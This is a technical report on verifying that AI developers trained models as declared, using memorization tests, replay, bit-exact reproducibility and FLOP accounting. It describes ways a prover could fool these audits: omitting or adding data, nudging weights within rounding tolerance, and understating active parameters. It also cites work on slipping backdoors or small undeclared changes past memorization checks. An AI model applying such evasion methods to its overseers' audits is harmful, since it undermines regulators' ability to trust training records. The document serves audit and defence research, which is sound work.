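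ΔM(x, i) = M(x, Wᵢ) − M(x, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the loss before the segment is 3.40 on x and 3.30 on held-out text, so M is −0.10. After the segment the losses are 3.10 and 3.28, so M is 0.18 and the delta is 0.28. The model has improved much more on x than on text in general, as it should if x was in the segment. Losses are noisy, so one example proves little, but a sample of examples can be convincing.

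To check the order, the verifier finds the median delta for examples drawn from the whole run, then counts how many of the segment's declared examples lie above it. If the declared order were false, each example would have a 50% chance of lying above the median. With 100 examples, the chance of 70 or more lying above it would be about 4 in 100,000.

The same measurements give an upper limit on the share of declared data that the prover left out. The verifier sets a cutoff so that, say, 10% of held-out examples have a delta below it. Few examples fall below the cutoff if the model really trained on them. Omitted examples behave like held-out text, and about 10% of them do. Writing b for the share of a group that falls below the cutoff, and κ for the share of the segment's data left out,

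b(declared) = (1 − κ) × b(trained) + κ × b(held-out) ≥ κ × b(held-out)

Dividing by b(held-out) gives the bound:

λ = b(declared) / b(held-out) ≥ κ

Suppose a segment has 1,000 declared examples, and 0.5% of genuinely trained examples fall below the cutoff. If the prover trained on all of them, 5 fall below the cutoff and λ is 0.005/0.10 = 0.05. If the prover skipped 200, about 20 of those fall below the cutoff, along with 4 of the other 800, so λ is 0.024/0.10 = 0.24, slightly above the 0.20 share actually skipped. A low λ rules out a large omission, but a high λ doesn't prove that the prover skipped anything, so the verifier replays the segment to check.

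### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues tested all this on the same GPT-2 model as before and on three models from the Pythia suite, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI had published Pythia's checkpoints and the exact order of its training data.

In the GPT-2 run, the average advantage for each segment's data was greatest at the checkpoint right after that segment. The same pattern appeared when the model went through the data twice, and it disappeared when the researchers tested the checkpoints against a random order. The pattern was clearer in larger models. In the 70-million-parameter model it was faint near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but in the 1-billion-parameter model it was still clear at the last few checkpoints.

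They then made false transcripts of several kinds:

| False transcript | Result of the memorization test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together | Memory of earlier segments stops abruptly at the join | A large jump in the weights |
| Calculated checkpoints in place of trained ones | The expected memory of the declared data is missing | None in the loss curve, which looked smooth |
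| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data left out | λ is clearly higher than for an honest segment | Replay can confirm it |
| Undeclared data added to a segment | Nothing unusual | A spike in the weight change, and a failed replay |

The smallest omission tested was 5%, and λ distinguished it from honest training over 20 repetitions while using 1% of the data. The bound was loose for the smallest Pythia model and tight for the two larger ones. With the 1-billion-parameter model, it stayed at about 0.05 for honest segments even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints, so a prover would not need to save checkpoints often.

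The tests take little compute because they only calculate losses, which needs about a third as much compute as a training step on the same text. For each segment the verifier needs four samples of 1% each: the declared examples at the checkpoints before and after, held-out text, and examples from the rest of the run. The total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or 1.3% of the original training compute. For Chinchilla, that would take about 90 days on one H100 at peak speed, compared with 200 days for the 300 replays in the earlier example.

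The memorization test can't detect added data because the verifier can only test examples it knows about. The verifier still has to replay training to find added data, but replay can be quite sensitive. When Choi and colleagues added about 3% more data to one segment of the smallest Pythia model's training run, replaying that segment revealed the difference.

A few added training examples are the hardest to detect, because they barely affect the weight changes and may sit in a single segment that nobody replays. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. Very small direct edits to the weights can also escape it, as might combinations of attacks that it would catch individually. This weakness matters little for a rule on total training compute, since a few extra documents add almost nothing to the total, but it could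 make the protocol useless for enforcing a ban on a particular kind of data.

### Tests by other groups on newer models

Later work supports the memorization effect. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model derives from another by correlating how well a model predicts training examples with when those examples appeared in training. They studied Pythia and the newer OLMo and OLMo 2 models, at sizes from 1 to 12 billion parameters. The correlation is weak, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it is clear when measured over enough examples. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments).

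They also found what looks like a false record in a widely used model. The documentation for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model says it was trained on a version of the text collection with duplicates removed. But the model's predictions fit the order of the version that still contains the duplicates, and the odds of so strong a match by chance were about 1 in 10^60. The test required no earlier checkpoints. However, the persistence of the traces is a drawback for an auditor, because a developer could train on a great deal of undeclared text afterwards and the test would still detect the declared order.

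The memorization check has done less well in direct tests as a defence. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and tried to change a few of its predictions without failing various audits. Their version of the memorization check, applied to segments of ten steps, did not constrain the manipulation at all. This matches the weakness that Choi and colleagues concede, which is that a model can train on all its declared data, memorize it normally, and still contain a small undeclared change. Replaying the steps and comparing the gradients did prevent the manipulation. Comparing weights after a replay also worked for single steps, but became too permissive as the segments grew longer.

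Liu and Sharma (2026) reach a similar conclusion about added data in *Training Witnesses*. In their comparison, the check by Choi and colleagues was reasonably fast but could not reliably detect extra sequences. Liu and Sharma propose an alternative. At every update, it records a compact fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the optimizer state and the batch, and it later replays about 1% of the updates. On models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected added, omitted and substituted data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found were enough to poison a model. For the largest model, it made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory.

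In those tests the tampering was spread evenly over the run. If the trainer packed all the undeclared examples into one update, replaying 1% of updates at random would find them only 1% of the time. The practical version of the system also assumes that a protected program can run on the trainer's own machine without the trainer being able to alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, one of the system's intended uses, but it is a strong one to make against the government hackers Shavit has in mind.

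How the verifier obtains its evidence also matters. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks of up to 500,000 parameters and tested whether statistics reported by the trainer could expose partly made-up runs. When the trainer filled the gaps with slightly altered statistics from genuine training, the detectors did little better than chance, scoring a made-up run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time. By contrast, ten random replays caught every run in which half the steps were invented, and between about half and two thirds of those in which a tenth were. The memorization test has an advantage over reported statistics because the verifier calculates the losses itself from committed checkpoints, so a prover can pass only with checkpoints that predict the declared text unusually well.

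### Narrowing the range of acceptable runs

Baker and colleagues treat random starts, random data order and memorization as examples of a general approach, in which the verifier replays part of the run and also requires the whole record to satisfy constraints that a forgery would probably break. Their list includes several further possibilities:

| Constraint | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|
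| More detailed results | A replay also reproduces gradients and the numbers passed between layers |
| Independent logs | A replay reproduces values that devices on or near the chips recorded during the run |
| Timing | The prover had certain results by a certain time, or produced them in a certain order |
| Familiar regularities | Losses follow a scaling law, and gradients from different batches are not nearly identical |
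| Sensitivity | Changing the data, weights or training method has the expected effect |
| Program structure | The code has the form of ordinary gradient descent |

The last of these deals with a gap in replay. The verifier runs the prover's own program, so if that program copies stored weights instead of calculating an update, the replay will match perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to come in separate parts: one that calculates the loss, one that calculates the gradient, and a short update rule that depends only on gradients. They mention limiting that rule to 10,000 characters, which would leave no room to hide a model in it. The verifier could also ask where a random sample of the data came from, such as its position in a public collection.

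Each constraint adds a condition that a forger must meet along with all the others, but some would also exclude honest developers. For example, a company that deliberately trains on its data in stages cannot shuffle everything, and an unusual training method may not follow familiar regularities. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear which constraints would be enough to rule out forgeries, and note that researchers have done only limited testing of them.

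### Why reinforcement learning weakens the commitment

All the defences based on data order require the data to exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the data usually don't exist by then. The current model generates answers to a set of prompts, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next answers. A developer cannot publish a hash of this material in advance, because most of it will come from versions of the model that do not exist yet.

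Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol, and Shavit leaves it as an open problem. This is a serious gap because Shavit would like rules to cover, among other things, the share of training that uses reinforcement learning.

Choi and colleagues have a version for data that arrive in instalments, in which the prover hashes each instalment before training on it and derives a new seed from the hash. This works if each instalment is too large for the prover to try variants until it gets a data order it likes. It offers less protection in reinforcement learning, even with large instalments. A commitment made before training is valuable because the prover has to fix the data without knowing the weights that will process them. In reinforcement learning, the prover already has the current weights when it produces the next batch and could adapt the batch to them.

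The record may also be missing. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that developers typically discard the generated answers after the round of updates that uses them. To replay those updates, an auditor would need the developer to save the answers and their scores, or would need a way to generate them again.

Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the data was generated. A prover could commit in advance to the prompts, the scoring program, the rules for choosing words and the random seed. The verifier would then load a checkpoint, regenerate the answers and compare them with the recorded ones. This would restore much of the commitment's lost value, because the prover could no longer choose the answers. But a model generates each word from the words before it, so a rounding difference that changes one word can change the rest of the answer. The comparison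 is therefore much more convincing if the verifier's machine can reproduce the prover's arithmetic exactly.

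## Getting the same numbers on a second machine

An honest replay can end at slightly different weights from the original run because of rounding. Computers store each number in a limited number of bits, so two machines that do the same calculation in different orders round at different points and can get results that differ in the last digits.

### Why honest results differ

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The result depends on which pair it adds first:

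(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

In the first line, the machine rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, and both small numbers vanish.

AI chips keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the later digits. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in the common 32-bit format. Adding them in that order gives 0.200000003, which is as close to 0.2 as the format allows. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then subtracting 0.1 gives 0.200000018. Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI training, divides each sum among many parallel threads and then combines the partial results. How it divides and combines them depends on the chip's design, the software version and the amount of data it is processing at once.

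Donaghy and colleagues had to remove several other differences to make OPEN-1B replayable on almost any machine. These are the main ones, with the rule they adopted for each.

| Operation | How machines differ | Rule for OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Long sums | They add the terms in different orders | One fixed order everywhere |
| a × b + c | Some round only at the end, others also after multiplying | Always round twice |
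| Numbers extremely close to zero | Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while most other processors keep them | Always replace them with zero |
| Random numbers | The same seed gives different sequences | Calculate each number directly from the seed and its position |
| Averages | Some divide, others multiply by a rounded reciprocal | Always multiply by the reciprocal |

A single chip usually gives the same result each time it runs the same computation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran a 7-billion-parameter language model ten times on each of seven Nvidia GPU models, and all ten results on each were identical to the last bit. Results also matched between the H100 and H200, which share a core design, but not between the A100 and H100. The only random behaviour Cankaya found came from routines in which parallel threads add to a shared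 total in whatever order they finish. A computation is bitwise reproducible if it gives the same bits on different hardware as well as on repeated runs on one machine.

The differences start out tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested software that turns text into lists of numbers and found that changing how many texts were processed together in a batch altered the results by about 10^−7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^−4 in 16-bit arithmetic. In one 8-bit format, whose scale depends on the other texts in the batch, the change reached 0.03. Training magnifies these differences. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network on three types of GPU, using the same seed and software and turning on every available setting for repeatable results. The finished models' accuracy still ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

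### What a tolerance lets through

The tolerance in a replay test has to be larger than the rounding differences that occur when an honest run is repeated, so a dishonest prover can make any change smaller than the tolerance and still pass.

Suppose the weights move 10 units in each segment and the verifier accepts a gap of 0.1. The prover can train honestly, push the weights 0.1 units in a direction of its choice, and report the result as the next checkpoint, and every segment will pass. Over 10,000 segments, pushes in the same direction could add up to 1,000 units if later training did not undo them. Ordinary rounding errors of the same size would add up to only about 10 units, because they point in random directions and largely cancel. A verifier could look for a consistent direction in the errors, but it would need many replays to find one.

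Cankaya measured which false declarations the differences between chips can hide when a model is running. The test compared results from one type of GPU with replays on another, after misstating one setting at a time. Misstating the routine for attention (the part of a language model that relates words to one another) produced a mismatch about ten times the normal gap between the chips while the model was processing a text. Misstating the batch size produced a mismatch only 1.08 times the normal gap, which is too small to notice. A prover could therefore process undeclared examples alongside the declared ones, and a verifier with a different chip could not tell from the results.

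Exact agreement removes this room, because a difference of one bit changes the hash and fails the check.

An approximate match can still be useful. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, retrained an open 7-billion-parameter model on Google's chips and matched the original on held-out tests. This is good evidence that the published recipe produces a model of that quality, but it cannot show that the original developer followed it exactly, since a run that included a few undeclared documents would probably have matched as well.

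### Recording how the first machine rounded

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer record how it rounds, so that an auditor with a different chip can round the same way. The trainer calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after every layer. Differences between chips begin in the last few of the 64 bits, and the rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails to make the two machines agree when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. To take whole numbers as an example, if the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3, and the two runs drift apart from there. If the trainer has recorded that it rounded down, the auditor rounds down too and also gets 2. When a value is already very close to a whole number, the trainer marks the entry to be ignored, because if the trainer had rounded 2.9999 up to 3 and the auditor had 3.0001,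 copying "up" would give the auditor 4.

With this method, every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types produced identical weights, both for an image network with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The main drawback is the size of the logs. Training GPT-2 produced about 20 MB of compressed log for each 512-token step, or about 40 KB per token. At that rate, training even this small model on 400 billion tokens would produce about 16 petabytes. The auditor used very few of the log entries, correcting its own rounding about 21 times per step, but the trainer couldn't know in advance which entries the auditor would need.

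The log also gives a dishonest trainer some choice over the final model. A trainer that knows which chip the auditor uses can find the values that the two chips would round differently and pick whichever direction it prefers. With n such values, it can choose among up to 2^n slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not use this to plant a particular backdoor, because all of these models come from the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

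### Fixing the order of every operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the log method works only if differences between chips stay within the extra bits, which nobody can guarantee. The method also requires more precise arithmetic than the finished model needs, whereas developers train with fewer bits to save time and memory. The paper's alternative, RepOps, is a software library that performs every operation in the same order on every supported chip, so there are no rounding decisions to record. RepOps comes from Gensyn, a company that wants to create a global market where anyone can rent out computing power and customers can check the work.

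Fixing the order does not mean doing everything one operation at a time. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B is a separate sum:

Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₖBₖⱼ

The chip can calculate different entries at the same time and in any order, because they don't affect one another, but it has to add the terms within each sum in a fixed order. It runs slower because it can no longer split a single sum among several threads. In 32-bit arithmetic, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer than usual on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, an older and smaller GPU.

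Once honest machines always agree, any disagreement proves that somebody made an error or cheated, and the Verde protocol finds out who. It is for a client who gives the same training job to two providers and gets different models back. A referee with little computing power has to decide between them. Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and both providers saved a checkpoint every 400:

1. Each provider sends the referee the hashes of its 20 checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differ.
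2. Both rerun those 400 steps, now hashing the state every 20 steps, and the referee again finds the first difference.
3. Both rerun those 20 steps and hash the state after each one. This reveals the first step on which they disagree.
4. For that step, each provider lists all the operations in order, with hashes of the numbers that went into and came out of each. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
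5. If the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee does that one operation itself.

The providers rerun 420 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, because even the largest operations can be split into pieces that fit in a few dozen megabytes of memory. If the providers disagree about the inputs, the referee can decide who is right from the hashes and the client's instructions.

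Verde gives the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest. If both cheat in the same way, there is no disagreement to investigate. In an audit, the verifier would replace the second provider and replay only the segments it chose. If a replay doesn't match, the prover may say the verifier made the mistake, and rival governments could argue about that for a long time. A third party could use Verde to settle the dispute by checking a single operation, without having to trust either side.

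### Simulating the other chip

Cankaya's method leaves the prover's software unchanged. Since the chips almost always give the same result when they repeat a calculation, the verifier can predict their rounding if it knows enough about how they work. The prover has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it split the model across chips, the software versions (including any custom code), and the batch size each time data passed through the model. The verifier can then repeat the calculation on matching hardware, or simulate it with a program that runs on ordinary processors.

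The simulator copies each rounding decision. For example, when an A100 multiplies matrices in 16-bit arithmetic, it adds eight products at a time to a running total. It lines the numbers up with the largest, cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window, and adds what remains. For exponentials, the chip uses built-in tables that give slightly inaccurate results. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the chip and saved the results in a 4 GB table.

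The simulator exactly reproduced one of the two main parts of a layer in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on four types of Nvidia GPU. It also reproduced the other part, attention, with no differences across 71 million intermediate values, and a complete pass through all 36 layers on an A100. The remaining mismatches occurred on the H100 with short texts, where Nvidia's standard library sometimes switches to a proprietary routine that the simulator does not yet cover.

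Simulation is slow, but a verifier that checks a random sample needs little of it. Cankaya estimates that about 30 server processors could check 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each in a day, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. This estimate allows for a tenfold slowdown from the simulation.

These results cover only the forward pass, in which a model turns input into output. Training also needs a backward pass to calculate the gradients, and some widely used routines for that pass let threads add to shared totals in random order. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. Training takes roughly three times as much computing per token as a forward pass. If someone extended the simulator to the backward pass and each operation took about as long to simulate, the same 30 processors could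 simulate training on about 6 million tokens a day. OPEN-1B used almost 5 million tokens in a typical step, so the processors could simulate little more than one such step a day. That might be enough for checking single steps, but not for long segments.

### OPEN-1B: a whole run that anyone can replay

Donaghy and colleagues used fixed-order arithmetic for the complete training run of OPEN-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter model released in September 2026. They trained it on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s, in six machines of eight GPUs each. The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of training time. RepOps handled the arithmetic on each chip, but a single machine can replay the work of all 48 chips only if it also gets the same data and combines the results in the same way.

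Ordinary data-loading software often changes the order of the training data when the number of GPUs changes. Donaghy and colleagues instead define one long stream of text that doesn't depend on the hardware. Random-number generators with fixed seeds decide which source supplies the next document, and the order of files within each source and documents within each file. The software joins the documents and cuts the stream into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs, GPU number r takes every window whose number leaves a remainder of r when divided by R. Changing R changes which GPU processes a window, but every step still uses the same windows. Mainstream software is also gaining this feature. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that keeps batches identical when the number of GPUs changes.

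After processing its windows, each GPU has its own gradient, and the cluster has to average all 48. Standard communication software adds them in an order that depends on the layout of the cluster. For OPEN-1B, the eight gradients within a machine are always added in numerical order. The six machines then combine their results in pairs:

g = [ ((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆) ] × ⅙

Here g₁ to g₆ are the averages from the six machines. To replay a step, an auditor's computer does the work of GPU 0, then GPU 1, and so on up to GPU 47, adding the gradients in exactly this pattern. It keeps only a few partial sums at a time, so it doesn't need the memory of a cluster. The audit software runs on Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

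During training, the cluster also hashed the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step. The full state is public only every 100 steps, but an auditor can compare hashes at each step in between. Training stopped and restarted several times, and Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes to check that repeated steps gave the same results as before.

All this made training much slower. The table compares training in OPEN-1B's software with an optimized version of the same training in standard PyTorch, the most common training software.

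| Software | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs | Slowdown with 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 | 8.8× |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 | 5.2× |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 | 6.7× |

The real run used the setup in the last row. Training took 27.8 days and would have taken about four at PyTorch's speed. The run used about 5% of the GPUs' peak speed for the model's own arithmetic, compared with 27% for PyTorch on the same 48 GPUs. Hashing added six seconds to every step, but Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of that time by hashing on the GPUs.

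Most of the heavy calculations in training OPEN-1B used 8-bit arithmetic to make up some of the lost speed. But by the end of training, the model's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version. OPEN-1B also scored below OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, on most tests, though OLMo had ten times as much training data.

Donaghy and colleagues don't report how long a replay takes on one machine, but it can be estimated from their training speed. Eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second without hashing, so one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step of 4.7 million tokens. To check a step between two public checkpoints, an auditor first has to replay the steps leading up to it. A full segment of 100 steps would take about 25 hours, and the whole run about 880 days. Thirty auditors with one H100 each could replay the whole run in a month. A laptop could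 do the replay in principle, but much more slowly.

Dividing all the steps among many auditors would cover the steps that random sampling leaves unchecked. But the result is only as reliable as the auditors, because one of them could certify a step without running it. Assigning each step to several auditors would help, and a protocol like Verde could settle any disagreement.

### The distance to a frontier run

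Commercial models are much larger. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 had 30 trillion tokens of initial training data (Microsoft AI, 2026), 75 times as many as OPEN-1B. Open projects have also moved well beyond OPEN-1B's scale. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on 18 trillion tokens, 45 times as many as OPEN-1B. The model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so each token takes about 14 times as much arithmetic as in OPEN-1B. The whole run therefore needs more than 600 times as much computing.

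Larger models are also harder to replay. Each of OPEN-1B's GPUs could do the calculations for the whole model, but developers of larger models often split the calculations within a layer among several chips, which creates more sums that the software must do in a fixed order. The replay machine also needs room for the run's state. At 12 bytes per parameter, as in the earlier Chinchilla example, a checkpoint of the Marin model would take up 6.4 terabytes. An ordinary computer could store that on disks, but it would work through each step extremely slowly.

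A developer racing its competitors is unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown, and Shavit hoped to keep the overhead near 1%. But much of OPEN-1B's slowdown comes from making the run checkable on almost any device. A verifier with the same type of chip and the same software as the prover only needs training to be repeatable. Cankaya cites the technical report on DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, whose developers wrote repeatable routines for it and reported minimal overhead. Buying matching chips may therefore be much cheaper than slowing down every training run, if the verifier can get them.

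### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning adds text generation to the work that a verifier has to reproduce. Replaying an update from saved answers does not show that the model wrote all of those answers, since the developer could have inserted some. The verifier therefore has to regenerate at least a sample of the answers, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

Reproducing generated text is difficult with ordinary software. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models can give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token. A server's batch size varies with demand, which changes the order in which numbers are added and therefore how the sums are rounded. Suppose one token scores 5.0001 and another 5.0000. A rounding difference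 of 0.0002 can put the second token ahead and change the rest of the answer.

Cankaya's findings help more here than with ordinary training, because generating text needs only the forward pass. On matching hardware and software, repeated runs agreed to the last bit both when a model read a prompt and when it wrote one token at a time, as long as the batch sizes were the same, so the developer would have to record one extra number per generation step. Simulation on other hardware is less advanced, because Cankaya's exact matches in simulation were for whole texts processed at once, and writing one token at a time often uses different routines. Ortega, Decker and Boneville report that Gensyn offers a separate environment for rerunning models exactly, which supports more than 40 open models. Gensyn's documentation says parts of it are proprietary, so a suspicious government might not want to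 rely on it.

A verifier that can reproduce the forward pass perfectly still needs exactly the right weights, and these can be hard to recover. SemiAnalysis describes reinforcement learning systems in which one part generates answers and puts them in a queue while another part trains on them. If answers wait in the queue, the model has already changed by the time they are used, so the transcript has to record which version of the weights produced each answer. If the developer didn't save that version, the verifier must recreate it by replaying the training updates since the previous checkpoint, and a tiny error in those updates could change the regenerated answer.

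Training is also harder to reproduce when a model uses tools, because it may run a program or query a database partway through an answer and then continue from the reply. According to the documentation for retrain, a reinforcement learning library, a timestamp or generated file name in such a reply can change the next prompt and everything after it, even if all the seeds are the same. The library can record a real batch and replay the update from it without contacting the tools again. A verifier could similarly treat recorded replies as fixed inputs and check only the text the model wrote between them. The verifier would then need other evidence that the replies were genuine, because a prover could use invented ones to feed undeclared data into the training.

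## Working out what a declared run should have cost

A compute comparison, unlike a replay, needs only a few declared figures: the model's size, the number of training tokens, the type and number of chips, and how long the chips ran.

### Six operations per weight per token

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. A layer that turns m input numbers into n output numbers has m × n weights. For each token, the chip multiplies every weight by one of the inputs and adds the product to one of the outputs, which takes two FLOPs per weight. The forward pass of a model with N weights therefore takes about 2N FLOPs per token.

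The backward pass takes twice as many, because the chip has to work out two things for every layer. One is how the loss would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the layer below needs to continue the calculation. The other is the gradient for the layer's own weights. Each takes another multiplication and addition per weight, or 4N FLOPs together. With D training tokens, the total is

C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

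Updating the weights adds a few more operations per weight, but only once per step. Since a step covers millions of tokens in a large run, auditors can ignore these operations.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs, close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, used the same method, counting two FLOPs per parameter per token for the forward pass and multiplying by three to include the backward pass.

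### Where the rule needs correcting

The GPT-3 calculation ignores attention, which typically took less than 10% of the computing in models of that time. Comparing tokens with one another involves no weights, so 6N leaves this work out. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a common formula that includes it:

FLOPs per token = 6(N − E) + 12LHdS

L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, d the number of values each head handles per token, and S the context length, the number of tokens the model processes at once. For every pair of tokens, a head uses 2d FLOPs to compare them and another 2d to mix in the result. Including the backward pass triples this total from 4d to 12d, which gives the 12.

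E stands for the weights in the input embedding, a table that holds a list of numbers for each possible token. The model only looks up rows in this table, which takes no multiplication. A table of similar size at the other end of the model stays in the count, because the model multiplies by its weights to turn the final numbers into predictions.

As an example, the formula can be applied to a model with 8.03 billion parameters, 0.53 billion of them in the input embedding. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 128 values per head and a context of 8,192 tokens. The weights account for 45.0 billion FLOPs per token and attention for 12.9 billion, for a total of 57.9 billion. The simple rule gives 48.2 billion, which is 17% too low. Attention FLOPs per token grow in proportion to context length, so with a context of 131,072 tokens they would reach 206 billion, over four times as much as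 the weights. An auditor should therefore count any long-context phase separately.

The formula can also overstate the amount of computation. It counts every token as attending to the whole context, but in a language model each token attends only to earlier ones, and good software skips much of the unused half. Some models also limit how far back most layers can attend.

A much bigger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, the ones a token passes through. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the company Reflection that has 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, a third of the EU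 threshold. Mistakenly counting all the parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25, seven times the threshold. A developer could make a run look smaller by understating the number of active parameters, but replaying a single step would show how many experts each token goes through.

Finally, chips often do some of the arithmetic twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them takes a second forward pass, which raises the total from 6ND to 8ND. By convention, training compute excludes this repeated arithmetic, so the chips may do up to a third more arithmetic than the declared total.

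### Counting from the hardware

The other count starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. The chip loses the rest to recomputation and to waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Peak speed is easy to get wrong. Chipmakers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training can reach at most half that speed. For example, Nvidia advertises 360 × 10^15 operations per second for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, or 5 × 10^15 per chip, but the relevant peak is 2.5 × 10^15 per chip. An H100 can also do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an auditor who uses the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run will underestimate what the chips could have done.

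Published utilization figures vary widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, reports one of the highest figures, which is for small models. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) quotes the range for Meta's Llama 3.1. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for each training phase of an Italian mixture-of-experts model.

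| Training run | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | H100s | 38–43% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 512 to 1,024 H100s | 41% |
| EngGPT2, initial training | up to 512 A100s | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Beam | not compared here | 21%, or 18% including warm-up after restarts |
| EngGPT2, long-context phase | up to 512 A100s | 14% |
| EngGPT2, mid-training | 64 A100s | 8% |

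These figures are not strictly comparable, because only some developers include attention and some leave out time when the chips were idle. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tools for measuring AI infrastructure, divides by active time alone when it analyses Google's chips, which makes utilization look higher than it would over a whole run.

Utilization can also make the hardware count circular. Developers usually measure how many tokens per second the chips process, multiply by the FLOPs per token, and divide by peak speed. If the auditor puts that figure into the hardware formula, the result is just the first count again. It is more informative to treat utilization as the unknown:

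implied utilization = declared FLOPs ÷ (chip-seconds × peak speed)

The auditor can then judge whether the chips could plausibly have run at that level.

### The European Commission's two methods

Developers need a FLOP count to know whether they have reached the AI Act's threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how to get one. The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which still refers providers to the 2025 text.

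In an annex, the European Commission (2025) describes an "architecture-based approach", which counts the operations a model needs, and a "hardware-based approach", which uses the chip formula above. Providers may use either, or any other method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. Every operation counts the same, however many bits it uses.

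Because of the 30% margin, a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOPs may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 limit. The same could happen with any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24.

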